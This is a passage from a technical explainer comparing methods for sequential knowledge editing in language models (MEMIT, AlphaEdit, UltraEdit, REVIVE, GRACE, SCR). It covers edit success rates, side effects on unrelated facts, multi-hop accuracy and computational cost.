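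| MEMIT | 10,000, in rounds of 100 | 62.3% | 55.0% | 48.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000, in rounds of 100 | 95.6% | 84.6% | 62.2% |

UltraEdit calculates each update in one step from a hidden state and its gradient. Its lifelong normalization keeps adjusting the scale of these inputs as their distribution shifts. With UltraEdit, the model answered 77.6% of the edited ZsRE questions correctly, and its text remained almost as varied as the original model's, so the weak CounterFact result doesn't necessarily mean that the model collapsed.

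The number of edits per round affects these comparisons. On GPT-2 XL, anchored AlphaEdit had 72.4% success after 10,000 ZsRE edits applied one at a time, but 97.1% when they were applied 500 at a time. With larger rounds, the formula resolves more conflicts together, as in the example with two keys.

Norm anchoring changed the time per edit by at most about 1%. Editing is still slow. AlphaEdit takes 6.8 seconds per edit, so 20,877 single edits take about 39 hours on one graphics processor. REVIVE adds work by decomposing each original matrix and filtering every update.

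Discarding or shrinking parts of each update without accounting for earlier edits helps much less. Bingqing Liu and colleagues tested four such methods on top of a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits, and the methods postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

### What a stable norm leaves unchecked

An exploding norm is a useful warning, but a stable norm is little evidence that individual facts are intact. Suppose a matrix maps two perpendicular keys of equal length to 1 and −1. Swapping the two outputs makes both facts wrong but leaves the norm unchanged.

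The anchored Llama-3-8B model shows the same problem at scale. It favored the wrong answer on about 10% of questions about other subjects before editing and about 40% after 20,877 edits, although its norm was stable and it had avoided a general collapse. GPT-J had a similar increase, from 16% to 39%.

Joint editing did better on a stricter measure, which requires the original answer to be the most probable of all. After 10,000 edits with the joint version of AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B scored 20.8% on questions about other subjects. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, scored 21.6%. These scores can't be ranked directly against those for norm anchoring because the measures differ, but they show that a long sequence of edits can disturb other facts less than it did in the anchored model.

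On questions that combine several edited facts, accuracy with anchored AlphaEdit was 16.7% after 100 edits and 17.5% after 3,000. With ordinary AlphaEdit, it fell to almost zero. Anchoring therefore preserved the model's ability to combine edited facts, but that ability was already weak after 100 edits.

Edited models show further problems when they are tested on answers they write themselves. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, it solved mathematical problems about as well as before. But in their sequential editing test on ZsRE, it answered only 46% of edited questions correctly, and its score on unrelated questions fell from 15.5% to 8%. The model sometimes produced the right next word and then returned to the old fact in its reasoning.

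They also tested SCR, which keeps new facts as text and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. It answered 90% of the edited questions correctly and left the score on unrelated questions at 15.5%, though the retrieval step and longer prompts make each answer slower.
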